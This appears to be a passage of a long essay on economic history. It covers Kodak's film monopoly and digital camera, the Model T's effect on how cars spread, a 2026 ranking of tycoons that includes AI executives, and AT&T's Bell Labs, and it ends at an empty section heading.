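Kodak had no charter or territory and earned its money from people who chose to buy cameras, film and prints. It still dominated American photography for most of the twentieth century. Kodak invented the digital camera and later went bankrupt, but it did not ignore its invention, contrary to how business writers now mainly remember it.

### Selling cameras to people who knew no chemistry

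In the 1870s, photographers had to coat a glass plate with light-sensitive chemicals in a dark tent, expose it for 20 seconds to five minutes, and develop it before it dried (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*). The equipment weighed 40 to 70 pounds, and a mid-range set cost about $50. George Eastman, a bank clerk in Rochester, New York, started with a machine that coated plates in advance with a dry emulsion, so photographers no longer needed the tent. He then replaced the glass with a roll of coated paper and, from 1889, with transparent plastic.

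The first Kodak camera went on sale in 1888 for $25, loaded with film for 100 pictures. Owners who had used up the film posted the whole camera to Rochester with $10. Kodak's staff developed and printed the pictures, put in a new roll and posted everything back. This suited the film of the day, because someone had to peel the image off its paper backing before making a print, and most amateurs would have ruined it. Eastman's advertisements promised "You press the button, we do the rest", and customers could now take pictures without knowing how to develop them.

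Kodak had a $5 camera by 1895 and a $1 camera, the Brownie, by 1900. Eastman could afford to sell so cheaply because he expected to earn his money on film. He wanted each camera to bring in at least as much profit from film as from its own sale, and he believed that "every camera is good for at least twenty spools of film". A six-picture roll for the Brownie cost 15 cents, so over the life of a $1 camera a typical owner would spend

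20 × $0.15 = $3

on film, before paying anyone to develop it. Kodak shipped more than 150,000 Brownies in the first year.

Other inventors were working on most of the parts. Hannibal Goodwin, a New Jersey clergyman, applied for a patent on plastic film in 1887, and after a long lawsuit Kodak paid $5 million in 1914 to the company that owned the patent. Samuel Turner's Boston Camera Company introduced daylight-loading film in 1892, and Eastman bought the company in 1895. A roll-film camera for amateurs would probably have appeared within a few years without him. But no rival had the rest of Eastman's business, which combined a finishing service, heavy advertising and drugstore sales with a factory that made 400 miles of film a month by 1896. That combination probably sped up the arrival of mass photography more than the film did, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

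### Kodak's share of film and cameras

Articles about Kodak often say that in 1976 it sold 90 per cent of the film and 85 per cent of the cameras in the United States. The film figure is about right. The best evidence comes from an antitrust suit by Berkey Photo, a New York company that developed film and made cameras. According to the federal appeals court in New York, in *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979), Kodak's share of American film sales had exceeded 82 per cent by volume and 88 per cent by value in every year since 1952.

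The camera figure is wrong for 1976. Kodak's share of simple amateur cameras was at least 61 per cent by volume between 1954 and 1973, and it reached 90 per cent of revenue only in the peak year of 1964. By 1976, pocket cameras that took Kodak's 110 film cartridge made up nearly four-fifths of sales, and Kodak's share of those had fallen below half. Even if it had sold every other camera in that market, its overall share would have been at most about

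0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%

Film was the main bottleneck for rival camera makers, who depended on Kodak to supply film that fitted their cameras. Kodak's own lawyer told the jury that the company could set prices "pretty much without regard to the products of competitors".

### Film balanced for light skin

Because Kodak sold nearly all the film, its decisions about chemistry affected almost everyone who had their picture taken. From the 1940s, Kodak supplied photo laboratories with a reference picture for colour printing, which showed a light-skinned woman in high-contrast clothing with colour patches and a grey scale. Technicians adjusted their machines until she looked right, then printed customers' pictures to match. They called the picture a Shirley card, apparently after the first model, and many of the cards carried the word "normal".

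Lorna Roth, a media scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, traced this history in a 2009 study, *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*. She argues mainly that the film's chemistry favoured the way light skin reflects light. In a passage that Priceonomics quotes, Roth writes that manufacturers could have made film more sensitive to yellow, brown and reddish skin from the start, but would first have had to recognise the need. In NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), she said they had not done so because most people buying cameras in the 1950s were white.

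In the 1950s, Kodak had a contract to take school photographs in Rochester. The photographer could adjust the settings to get a good picture of a dark-skinned child alone, but no single setting suited a mixed group, so darker children's faces lost their features and lighter ones were overexposed. Parents objected, but *A Matter of Skin* (2016), an article by Roth in ZUM, reports that Kodak acted only after business customers complained in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company could not show the difference between its dark and milk chocolate, and furniture makers could not show the grain of their wood. Earl Kage, who had managed Kodak's research studios, recalled that the company had never considered that a better range of browns would also improve pictures of dark skin, according to 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards*. Kodak also wanted to sell more film in Japan, where Fuji dominated.

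The first improved film, Vericolor III, came in the early 1980s, about a quarter of a century after the parents' complaints, and was for professionals. Before then, the director Jean-Luc Godard had refused to use Kodak film on a 1978 assignment in Mozambique. Gold Max, for ordinary customers, followed in the 1990s. A Kodak manager said in 1997 that it could capture "the details of a dark horse in low light", which Roth suspects was a coded way of saying that it suited dark skin. Kodak produced cards showing Black, white and Asian women in 1996 and 1997.

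How much of this was Kodak's choice is debatable. Film of the 1950s could record only a limited range of light and dark, so groups of people with both light and dark skin would have been hard to photograph on any brand. PPOC (2021), an article from Canada's professional photographers' association, reports that Kodak and Fuji ran tests in several countries and found that buyers preferred lighter complexions. Television and cinema technicians also used white women as their reference, so another American film manufacturer would probably have done the same at first. Kodak's dominance did more to prolong the problem than to cause it. Black families who disliked the results had almost no other brand to buy, and their complaints put little pressure on Kodak, while a large advertising client could take its business elsewhere.

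### What the courts stopped and what they allowed

The US government first challenged Kodak before the First World War. In 1915 a federal court found that it had monopolised amateur cameras, film and finishing by buying up rivals and imposing restrictive terms on dealers. Kodak appealed, but dropped the appeal in 1921 and accepted a consent decree that made it sell many of the businesses it had bought. The decree also banned it from signing exclusive deals with shops and from making film for sale under other brands. It did little about Kodak's advantage in film, which lay in its research and factories.

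By the early 1950s Kodak included the cost of processing in the price of every roll of colour film. Few customers would pay a second time to have somebody else develop it, so Kodak also had 96 per cent of colour finishing. A second decree, in 1954, ended the practice and made Kodak license its process to competitors. Its share of finishing fell to 69 per cent within two years and to 10 per cent by 1976, when the country had about 600 independent finishers. Most of them still bought their colour printing paper from Kodak. Its share of that paper fell from 94 to 67 per cent between 1968 and 1975, but it still earned about 60 cents on every dollar of sales.

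Berkey's suit tested whether Kodak could still use its dominance in film to take over neighbouring markets. In March 1972, without warning competitors, Kodak announced a camera about an inch thick, together with a cartridge to fit it, a new film called Kodacolor II and a new developing process. For 18 months it sold the new film only in the new cartridge. Eight days before the announcement, Kodak's technicians had listed 11 problems with the film, including a shorter shelf life than planned, but customers still bought nearly three million of the cameras in 1972. The first rival model shipped around Christmas, about nine months after the announcement, but Kodak kept at least half of the sales of such cameras until 1976.

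A jury sided with Berkey on almost every point, and the trial judge set the damages and costs at $87 million. The Second Circuit threw out the part of the award for lost camera sales, holding that Kodak had no duty to tell other camera makers about a new product in advance. It was stricter about film developing, ruling that a company may not use a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another, even if it does not try to monopolise the second. It sent several claims back for a new trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1980, and the companies settled the next year for a small fraction of the original award. Kodak's new process, C-41, became the standard for colour negative film and remains so, a good example of path dependence.

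Kodak asked a court to end both decrees in the 1990s, when it still sold 67 per cent of American film. The judge found that a 5 per cent price rise would cost Kodak 10 per cent of its sales, and concluded that it had lost its power over the market. The Department of Justice drew the opposite conclusion from the same sensitivity to price. A company that sets its price to maximise profit follows the rule

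(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

where elasticity is the percentage of sales lost for each 1 per cent rise in price. Here it is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so half the price is markup and film sold for twice what an extra roll cost to make. The appeals court upheld the judge in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co* (1995), partly because it accepted that Kodak was competing in a world market, where its share was only 36 per cent. The government's arithmetic shows how much Kodak still earned on each roll just as digital cameras were arriving.

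### Sasson's camera and its competitors

In 1974 Steven Sasson, a young Kodak engineer, was looking for a use for a new light-sensitive chip from Fairchild Semiconductor, Marsh recounts in *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*. Bell Labs had invented this kind of chip, the charge-coupled device, five years earlier. By December 1975 Sasson had a working camera. It weighed eight pounds, recorded 10,000 black-and-white pixels, and took 23 seconds to write each picture to a cassette tape. To see the picture, he had to play the tape back through a television.

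Sasson showed his digital camera to several groups of executives. Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* repeats his later remark that they were sure nobody would choose to view photographs on a television. They also objected to the poor image and the likely cost. The objections were reasonable at the time. The cheap film cameras most Americans owned took pictures equivalent to about two million pixels, 200 times as many as Sasson's chip recorded. Closing that gap would take between seven and eight doublings. At one doubling every two years, roughly the pace at which chips were improving, a digital camera would need about 15 years to catch up, and longer to become cheap.

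Kodak patented the camera in 1978 and did not sell it. Other companies then took much the same route, at prices and dates that Vinokurova and Kapoor have mostly collected:

| Year | Camera | Pixels | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Sony Mavica, a prototype | 279,300 | about $660 (Sony's estimate) | On sale about six years later |
| 1986 | Canon RC-701 | 380,000 | $2,595 | Aimed at newspapers, which could send pictures by telephone |
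| 1991 | Kodak DCS, for professionals | over 1 million | $20,000 or more | 974 sold by 1994 |
| 1994 | Apple QuickTake 100, made by Kodak | about 300,000 | $749 | 80,000 sold in its first year |

Sony's and Canon's cameras stored a still frame of analogue video on a small floppy disk, so they were not digital in today's sense. Fuji demonstrated a camera that saved digital files to a memory card in 1988, and Casio put a viewing screen on the back of a cheap digital camera in 1995. Worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999.

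Kodak also developed part of the design that became standard in digital cameras. A light-sensitive chip measures only brightness, so it cannot record colour on its own. In 1976, the Kodak scientist Bryce Bayer patented a solution that covers the chip with a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters. The mosaic has twice as many green filters as red or blue ones because the eye is most sensitive to green. The camera estimates the missing colours at each point from the neighbouring points. Most phone cameras still use a version of his pattern.

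### Whether Kodak ignored digital

The popular story has some support. In 1989 Sasson and his colleague Robert Hills built a digital camera much like a modern one, and Kodak's marketing department resisted it, but the company was selling a professional digital camera two years later. The fact-checking site Snopes calls the claim that Kodak hid Sasson's invention an oversimplification, since in 1975 the company had neither a finished product nor a market for one.

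*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) draws on company papers and interviews with 23 former managers and scientists. It reports that Kodak forecast in 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. One securities analyst estimated that Kodak was losing $200 million to $400 million a year on electronic photography, or $2 billion to $4 billion over the decade he considered. In 2004 and 2005 Kodak led the American market for digital cameras.

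Former managers have reason to remember themselves as far-sighted, but the losses and the cameras are documented. Still, Kodak invested in ways that kept film central. Its Photo CD of 1992 stored scans of a customer's negatives on a disc at about 18 million pixels each, and managers hoped that people who had seen such sharp pictures would reject the coarse ones from digital cameras. Customers cared more about seeing a picture at once and sending it to friends, and Kodak's decades of control over the direction of film did not enable it to change that preference.

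Kodak succeeded in digital cameras but struggled to profit from them. It had made its money selling film, which digital cameras don't use. Film was also hard to make, so only a handful of companies competed, while any electronics firm could buy the parts for a digital camera. Willy Shih, who once ran Kodak's consumer digital business, makes this a large part of his case against the popular story in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016). Kodak's digital cameras did not break even until 2003, and by then price competition had left little profit for any manufacturer.

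Patents were the most profitable part of Kodak's digital work. Kodak put its income from them at more than $3 billion between 2001 and 2012. Most of it came from inventions that followed Sasson's, such as a way of previewing pictures on a camera's screen. Sasson's own patent expired in the 1990s, before digital cameras sold in large numbers, though some popular accounts say it earned billions of dollars until 2007.

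Kodak also looked outside photography for a replacement for film. Its copiers lost money in most years. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling, mostly with borrowed money, and it sold the business in pieces six years later because film profits could not support both the debt and Kodak's other needs. Then it tried to repeat the film model with printers and ink, launching its first home printers in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. Phones soon replaced most cheap digital cameras, and people printed fewer pictures. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012 and sold its digital patents for about $525 million, less than a quarter of its advisers' estimate.

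The survival of Kodak's main competitor, Fujifilm, shows that bankruptcy was avoidable. Fujifilm suffered the same loss of film sales, but it used its skill in coating thin plastic to make films for flat-screen displays, and it built businesses in medicine and cosmetics. These businesses saved it, rather than its cameras. Kodak's managers therefore had some control over whether the company survived, but much less over whether digital photography could be as profitable as film had been.

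### How much Kodak's caution delayed digital cameras

The best argument that Kodak held back digital photography is that a public demonstration in 1976 might have frightened film companies and camera makers into starting their own projects, as Sony's did in 1981. But even with several rich companies trying, sales took 18 years from Sony's demonstration to reach a million cameras a year. The companies were waiting for better chips, cheap memory and home computers for viewing the pictures, and most of these came from industries where Kodak had little influence. Unlike the Bell System, which could keep an invention off its own telephone network, Kodak could not keep electronics firms out of photography. Its patent also made the design of Sasson's camera public.

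An earlier launch might have given professional photographers a usable digital camera a year or two sooner, around 1989 instead of 1991. For everyone else, Kodak's caution probably caused almost no delay, and its work on sensors and colour filters may have shortened the wait. The caution mostly hurt Kodak's own shareholders and staff. The company employed more than 145,000 people in the 1980s and about 3,900 in 2024.

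## Ford: the Model T and the spread of the car

Kodak's cheap cameras probably brought mass photography forward, but nobody has measured by how much. The evidence on Ford is better because the Model T was cheap in the United States and expensive almost everywhere else, so economists can compare places where many people could afford it with places where few could. Eli, Hausman and Rhode do this in *The Model T* (*Journal of Economic History*, 2025), a revision of their 2023 working paper of the same title.

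### One cheap car

In 1908 more than half the cars sold in the United States cost over $1,375, when a factory worker earned about $518 a year. Arkansas had 790 cars at the end of 1909, one for every 2,000 residents. Many farmers disliked cars, which scared their horses. Eli and colleagues mention some near Sacramento who dug ditches across the roads to stop them. Cheap cars were poorly made. The Brush Runabout, for example, cost $500 and had a wooden axle and solid rubber tyres.

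Henry Ford wanted a car that was cheap and good, and his company began delivering the Model T in October 1908. It used vanadium steel, which is strong for its weight, so the car weighed about 1,200 pounds and needed only a small engine. It sat high enough off the ground for unpaved roads. A farmer who could mend a petrol-driven pump could usually mend a Model T. Ford left out whatever he thought buyers could do without. He offered no electric starter until 1919, and from 1914 to 1925 the car came only in black.

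Some of the company's owners opposed this strategy. Alexander Malcomson, the coal dealer who had provided much of the initial money, preferred expensive cars, and Ford bought him out in 1906. Ten years later the Dodge brothers, also shareholders, sued because Ford was spending profits on expansion and lower prices instead of dividends. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million in 1919 but did not interfere with his pricing, and Ford bought out the remaining shareholders that year. He could have chosen a different strategy, since other carmakers were doing well by selling to the rich.

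The historian David Hounshell's figures for the standard open car, the touring model, show how quickly the price fell:

| Year | Price | Model Ts sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | $850 | 5,986 |
| 1909 | $950 | 12,292 |
| 1910 | $780 | 19,293 |
| 1911 | $690 | 40,402 |
| 1912 | $600 | 78,611 |
| 1913 | $550 | 182,809 |
| 1914 | $490 | 260,720 |
| 1915 | $440 | 355,276 |
| 1916 | $360 | 577,036 |

The Model T's price had already fallen by 42 per cent from its 1909 peak when Ford introduced a moving assembly line for chassis in the second half of 1913, although people often credit the line with these cuts. The earlier savings came from building a single model in growing numbers, with standard parts and, from 1910, in a new factory at Highland Park near Detroit. The moving line then cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from 12.5 hours to 2 hours 38 minutes within a few months. In 1914 Ford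 made about 20 cars per employee, compared with just over four in the rest of the American industry. This comparison somewhat overstates Ford's advantage, because its rivals' cars were mostly bigger and more elaborate.

Wartime inflation pushed the Model T's price up to $575 in 1920, but it had fallen to $355 by the end of 1921. Eli and colleagues calculate that the price, adjusted for inflation, halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921. Most of the second halving came from inflation, since the price in dollars fell by only about a fifth after 1915 while consumer prices rose by about three-quarters.

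### Why rural buyers matter

Fords, nearly all of them Model Ts, made up 29 per cent of the cars on American roads in 1914, 42 per cent in 1917 and 47 per cent in 1922. These shares don't show that Ford increased car ownership, because it could have reached them by selling only to people who would otherwise have bought an Oldsmobile or a Buick.

Eli and colleagues therefore look at where the cars went. If the Model T had only taken customers from other makers, cars would have stayed in rich states and near big cities. Until 1908, car ownership grew at similar rates in rural and urban states. Between 1908 and 1915, cars per person grew by 840 per cent in the least rural quarter of states, by 1,320 and 1,800 per cent in the next two quarters, and by 2,050 per cent in the most rural quarter. California, Rhode Island and Massachusetts had the most cars per person in 1909, but by 1919 South Dakota,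 Nebraska and Iowa had overtaken them.

Car ownership also came to depend much less on income. Among states with similar population density and literacy, a state with 10 per cent more income per person had about 16 per cent more cars per person in 1909, but only about 3 per cent more in 1919. This is the pattern one would expect as a luxury becomes a product that ordinary families buy.

The best evidence comes from Eli and colleagues, who know how many cars were Fords in about 3,000 counties at the start of 1923. Where the rural share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, Ford's share of cars was about 1.5 points higher. The number of other cars per person was unrelated to how rural a county was. If farmers had simply become richer or keener on driving, rural counties should have had more cars of every make.

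Eli and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't proof. Rural areas might have adopted cars faster after 1908 without Ford, since these were good years for American farm incomes. Country people may also have wanted any cheap car, not a Ford in particular. But the second possibility only slightly weakens the case, because hardly any other company sold a cheap car worth having. Around 1913 the Model T accounted for 96 per cent of the cars sold for less than $600. It is still unclear whether another company would have sold a similar car if Ford had not, and how soon.

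### The same car at a higher price

Comparisons between countries test the idea in another way. Richer countries tend to have more of every new product, so Eli and colleagues set motor vehicles beside telephones. Each figure below is a country's number per person as a percentage of the American number, from the working paper:

| Country | Vehicles, 1913 | Vehicles, 1929 | Telephones, 1913 | Telephones, 1929 |
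|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 48 | 54 | 60 | 82 |
| Britain | 36 | 14 | 17 | 25 |
| Germany | 8 | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Switzerland | 11 | 8 | 26 | 41 |

Other countries were catching up with America in telephones but falling further behind, or barely gaining, in cars. The First World War must explain part of this in Europe, but the pattern was the same in neutral Switzerland. In Canada, which fought from 1914, the number of cars grew faster during the war than in the United States.

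Canada is the most useful comparison because it resembles the United States in many ways. In 1919 Manitoba had 524 cars for every 10,000 people, while North Dakota, across the border, had 1,261. Canada was poorer than the United States as a whole but richer than ten American states, and in 1929 only Alabama had fewer cars per person than Canada.

The Model T outsold all other cars combined in Canada in 1914, although it cost more there than in the United States. Eli and colleagues collected 1914 prices for 18 foreign countries from Ford's advertisements in old newspapers. A five-seat Model T cost $550 in Detroit, $650 in Toronto, $666 in Manchester, $1,011 in Auckland and $1,080 in Burgos, Spain. The published paper reports that the car cost 20 to 150 per cent more abroad and has 19 countries in its 1922 sample. The working paper gave a range of 20 to 130 per cent and had 13 countries in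 that sample.

Tariffs raised the price of the Model T in most countries, and Canada's was 35 per cent until 1926. But Ford also had a factory in Windsor, just across the river from Detroit, and engineers could travel between the two plants in a day. The Windsor factory sold cars throughout most of the British Empire, yet not at Detroit prices. Eli and colleagues cannot fully explain why. Ford itself evidently found it hard to copy whatever made production so cheap at Highland Park.

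### A claim that became weaker

In the introduction to their working paper, Eli and colleagues attributed America's rapid adoption of the car "in large part" to the Model T's success at home and relative failure abroad. The working paper's abstract and the published article use "in part" instead. In 2023 they called the Model T a largely exogenous shock, meaning a change that came from outside the car market they were studying, but in 2025 they stressed how hard it is to separate causes from effects. Good roads, car loans and nearby dealers encouraged people to buy cars, but car ownership also created demand for roads, loans and dealers.

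One argument in the working paper was later dropped. It suggested that if cars cost 20 per cent more in Canada and Canadians therefore bought 20 per cent fewer each year, Canada might have half as many cars after five years. That is a mistake, because buying 20 per cent fewer cars every year leaves a country with 20 per cent fewer cars. A price gap of that size would halve the number of cars only if buyers were much more sensitive to price.

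Cheng, Crucini and colleagues (2019), in *Early 20th Century American Exceptionalism*, a paper they revised in 2022, estimate that they were. Using records of American car exports to 23 countries between 1913 and 1940, they find a price elasticity of 3.8. At that rate, a price 20 per cent higher would leave

1.2^(−3.8) ≈ 0.50

or half as many cars, which is about what Canada had. The match is probably too good. Cheng and colleagues estimate the elasticity from the way car numbers rose as the American price fell, and roads and repair shops were improving over the same years, so price may be getting credit for their effects too.

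Cheng and colleagues give Ford a smaller role in explaining why car ownership differed between countries. In 1928 and 1929 the United States had 46 times as many cars per person as the median country in their sample, and their model predicts 42 times. Without differences in income, the predicted gap falls to about 7 times. Equalizing fuel costs as well reduces it to 2.8, and also removing tariffs, shipping costs and the extra margins on exported cars reduces it to 2.3. But many of these countries were much poorer than the United States, and income explains much less about Switzerland, which was richer than Alabama in 1929 but had less than a sixth as many cars per person. American fuel was cheap partly because fuel taxes were low, and Eli and colleagues suggest that taxes stayed low because so many voters drove. If so, some of the fuel effect may itself be due to the Model T.

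The two studies agree more closely about timing. Cheng and colleagues find that the falling American price explains 64 per cent of the change in car numbers over time in the median country, and income explains 22 per cent. The average price of an American car fell from $1,227 in 1913 to $659 in 1917, in 1940 dollars. Ford contributed to that fall by cutting its own price and selling a growing share of all cars. Cheng and colleagues do not estimate what the price would have been without Ford, so their result supports a large effect of Ford on how fast the car spread only if other American firms would have been slow to cut their prices.

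### A lead of about 13 years

Ford's competitors were slow to match its costs. The economist Daniel Raff estimated that Chevrolet, the cheapest make at General Motors (GM), roughly matched Ford's cost per car only in 1926 or 1927, about 13 years after Ford introduced the moving assembly line and 18 after it launched the Model T. By comparison, only a few months have recently separated the leading AI developers.

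Ford controlled no bottleneck that could protect this lead. It held no patent on mass production and let visiting engineers publish detailed accounts of its Highland Park factory. In 1911 it also won a court case that freed carmakers from paying royalties on the Selden patent, which supposedly covered every petrol car. Rivals soon bought similar machines, but Raff found that Ford's wider method of organising production did not spread until after the First World War.

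Ford's large sales also made it hard for rivals to compete. In June 1915 Chevrolet introduced the Four Ninety, named for its price of $490, the same as the Model T's. Ford kept cutting its price, while Chevrolet generally raised its own. By 1921 Ford sold about 60 per cent of American cars and trucks and Chevrolet about 4 per cent. Alfred Sloan, who later ran GM, wrote that it would have been suicidal to compete with Ford head on.

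Comparing Canada with the United States gives a rough estimate of how many years sooner cars spread because of Ford. In 1929 Canada had 1,024 cars for every 10,000 people, a level the United States had reached in about 1923, so it was around six years behind. Canada is an imperfect stand-in for an America without Ford, because its lower incomes make the gap too long and its many Model Ts make it too short. Without Ford, an American rival would probably have tried a good cheap car well before 1926, since the Four Ninety shows that GM was interested by 1915. It seems plausible that cars would have spread perhaps three to eight years later without Ford, but nobody has estimated the delay properly.

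### How Ford lost the market

Ford made more than two million Model Ts in 1923 and never made as many again. By then most Americans who wanted a basic car had one. Those buying a second car often wanted something better, and those buying their first could choose a used car, which might be more comfortable than a new Model T for the same money.

GM built its business around these customers. It took old cars in part exchange, lent buyers money through its own finance company, and changed its models often enough to make last year's look dated. Sloan priced Chevrolet a little above the Model T, hoping buyers would pay slightly more for a better car. He also benefited from the demand for closed cars, which kept out the rain. According to his memoirs, closed cars rose from 43 per cent of the industry's sales in 1924 to 85 per cent in 1927. The Model T's light chassis was a poor base for a heavy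 closed body. Ford responded to car loans with a savings plan, introduced in 1923, under which customers paid weekly instalments and received the car only when they had paid in full.

In January 1926 Ernest Kanzler, a senior Ford executive, wrote Henry Ford a long memorandum arguing that the Model T could no longer hold its position and that the company needed a new car. He was out of his job within months. The company stopped making the Model T in May 1927 without a replacement ready, and halted most production for about half a year while it retooled for the Model A. Chevrolet outsold Ford in 1927 and 1928. Ford regained the lead for two years, but Chevrolet held it for most of the 1930s.

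Half the cars on American roads were still Fords in 1926, when the company was already losing new buyers. A count of products in use can make a leader look secure after it has started to lose its lead. Ford also fell behind rivals abroad. Morris outsold it in Britain in 1924, and Citroën made more than twice as many cars in France in 1925. For some time after the First World War, Ford had refused even to move the steering wheel to the right for British drivers.

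Ford's effect on the car lasted after the company lost its lead, because other companies were by then mass-producing cars for ordinary buyers. Ford may also have had a more lasting effect on how Americans travel, but this is harder to show. France did not reach California's 1926 level of vehicles per person until 1974. Eli and colleagues suspect that early mass ownership led Americans to build cities around the car and undermined private streetcar companies, while European governments had taken over public transport before most people could drive. Around 2005 to 2010, the average American took 25 trips a year on public transport and the average German took 139. Eli and colleagues do not estimate how much of this difference is due to the Model T.

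### The Economist's ranking of tycoons

In 2026 The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* ranked Henry Ford first among American business leaders. The magazine picked the five people who had done most to control, distribute and popularise each of 11 waves of technology since the 1870s, from railways to the internet. It scored them on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, their personal wealth, and how firmly they controlled those companies. It adjusted the figures for the size of the economy or the population at the time.

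John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 1.5 per cent of America's annual output, compared with somewhat over 1 per cent for Ford's. But Ford's company employed about 0.15 per cent of the American population in 1925, and his family had owned the whole company since 1919. Such control could do harm as well as good. It let him keep making the Model T for too long and use his newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, to spread antisemitism.

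Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth, Elon Musk eighth (mostly because of Tesla and SpaceX) and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta eleventh. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, finished in the bottom half. Their laboratories employ few people, and none of the three controls a company the way Ford did. Altman's board briefly dismissed him in 2023, Amodei owns only a small part of Anthropic, and Hassabis reports to a superior at Google.

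The Economist admits that its scores for corporate control are subjective and that the data on many early tycoons are poor. Its choice of five people for each wave is also a judgement. Counting employees puts AI developers at a disadvantage, since a small staff with a lot of computing power may affect more people than a car factory. The ranking also compares Ford at his peak with companies that may be far from theirs, though The Economist notes that Ford Motor made the equivalent of about $1 billion a year in profit when it was ten years old, while OpenAI at the same age makes no profit.

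Other criteria give a very different order. In October 2026, *Vanity Fair* put Altman at the top of its list of the 50 people with the most influence on the economy, technology, politics and culture, according to the Polish newspaper report *„Vanity Fair” wskazuje nowych władców świata. Na czele Sam Altman* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026). The list reflects its editors' view of who matters now, so a person can rank highly before their company makes a profit or employs many people.

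The Economist goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that tycoons are "a necessary condition of innovation". It cites the working paper on the Model T as showing that Ford "largely explains" America's early lead in cars, a stronger claim than Eli and colleagues eventually published. It also cites the Danish research on founders, but transformative founders are interchangeable in that research's model. The scores measure how big a company became, regardless of whether another would have done the same. Sloan is also in the top ten, largely for building a company that took over much of the market Ford had created.

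## The Bell System: invention and delay under a telephone monopoly

Unlike Ford, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled something its competitors needed. By 1956 AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 85 per cent of local telephone facilities in the United States and 98 per cent of long-distance ones. Anyone who wanted to sell a telephone or an answering machine needed AT&T's permission to reach most customers. AT&T also owned Bell Labs, arguably the most inventive industrial laboratory of its time. Because it controlled both the network and the laboratory, AT&T sped up some technologies and held back others. Economists can measure part of the effect because the US government twice took away some of AT&T's control.

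### How telephone bills paid for research

The Bell operating companies ran the local networks and bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which made what Bell Labs designed. State regulators and, from 1934, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided what the system could charge. Put simply, they applied this rule:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

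The operating companies paid AT&T a licence fee, set as a percentage of their revenue, which covered basic research among other things. Regulators generally accepted the fee as an operating cost. By the 1950s it was about 1 per cent, or five cents on a $5 monthly bill. Western Electric paid for the design of particular products and recovered the money through its prices. Most firms that fund research risk their own profits, but AT&T could pass most of the cost to telephone users, who had no alternative provider. It could also use any improvement across a national network. The armed forces paid for much of Bell Labs' work too.

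According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), Bell Labs had 6,000 staff in 1950, including about 2,000 scientists and engineers, roughly 1 per cent of the country's total. Nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones, so the laboratory's research extended to metallurgy, physiology and psychology. Much of the work had no immediate use. A government investigation in the 1930s found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of the inventions they covered.

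### The transistor and its French twin

Long-distance calls depended on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which ran hot and burned out. In December 1947, Bell Labs physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts, a tiny fraction of a millimetre apart, onto a piece of germanium. A small current through one contact controlled a larger current through the other, so the device could amplify a signal. AT&T announced the transistor on 30 June 1948.

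Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working for a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, built almost the same device as Bell Labs. While working on radar detectors during the war, Mataré had noticed that two contacts close together on a crystal could affect each other. By his account, they got reliable amplification by June 1948, shortly before AT&T's announcement. They applied for a patent that August and called their device the transistron. The June date rests partly on Mataré's memory, but it is plausible because radar laboratories on both sides had spent the war learning to purify germanium and silicon, and shared knowledge of that kind tends to produce simultaneous inventions. If he was right, Bell Labs brought forward the first transistor by about six months.

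Bell Labs was harder to replace in the years that followed. The French authorities lost interest in the transistron, while Bell Labs learned to grow much purer crystals. By 1951 it had a working version of William Shockley's junction transistor, which was easier to make consistently. In 1952 AT&T taught engineers from about 40 companies, including Texas Instruments, how to make transistors, charging each company $25,000 as an advance on royalties.

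AT&T had a reason to share the transistor. The government had sued it in 1949, partly for refusing to license patents, and Watzinger and colleagues conclude from a case study that the lawsuit made the transistor spread faster. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, also thought the suit allowed an independent semiconductor industry to get started. The government therefore deserves some of the credit for how quickly other people could use AT&T's invention.

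### Information theory and Unix

Claude Shannon, a Bell Labs mathematician, published the theory of information in 1948. His best-known formula gives the greatest amount of data a noisy line can carry without errors:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is in bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies the line carries, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line that carries 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, has a limit of about 30,000 bits per second. Several engineers elsewhere published similar formulas around the same time. But Shannon also proved a general theorem that a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes below the limit, and nobody else seems to have been close to proving it. His theory may therefore have sped up progress more than the transistor, though any figure would be a guess. AT&T could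 not control who used the theory or charge them for it.

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing the operating system Unix at Bell Labs in 1969. A 1956 consent decree barred AT&T from businesses outside telecommunications, so it did not sell Unix as a normal product. Instead, it licensed the source code cheaply to universities, where students and researchers learned the system and rewrote parts of it. AT&T began charging far more once the decree no longer bound it, and in the 1990s its Unix subsidiary sued over a version descended from work at the University of California, Berkeley. Unix probably spread so widely because, for over a decade, AT&T was not free to exploit it commercially.

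### The answering machine in Hickman's office

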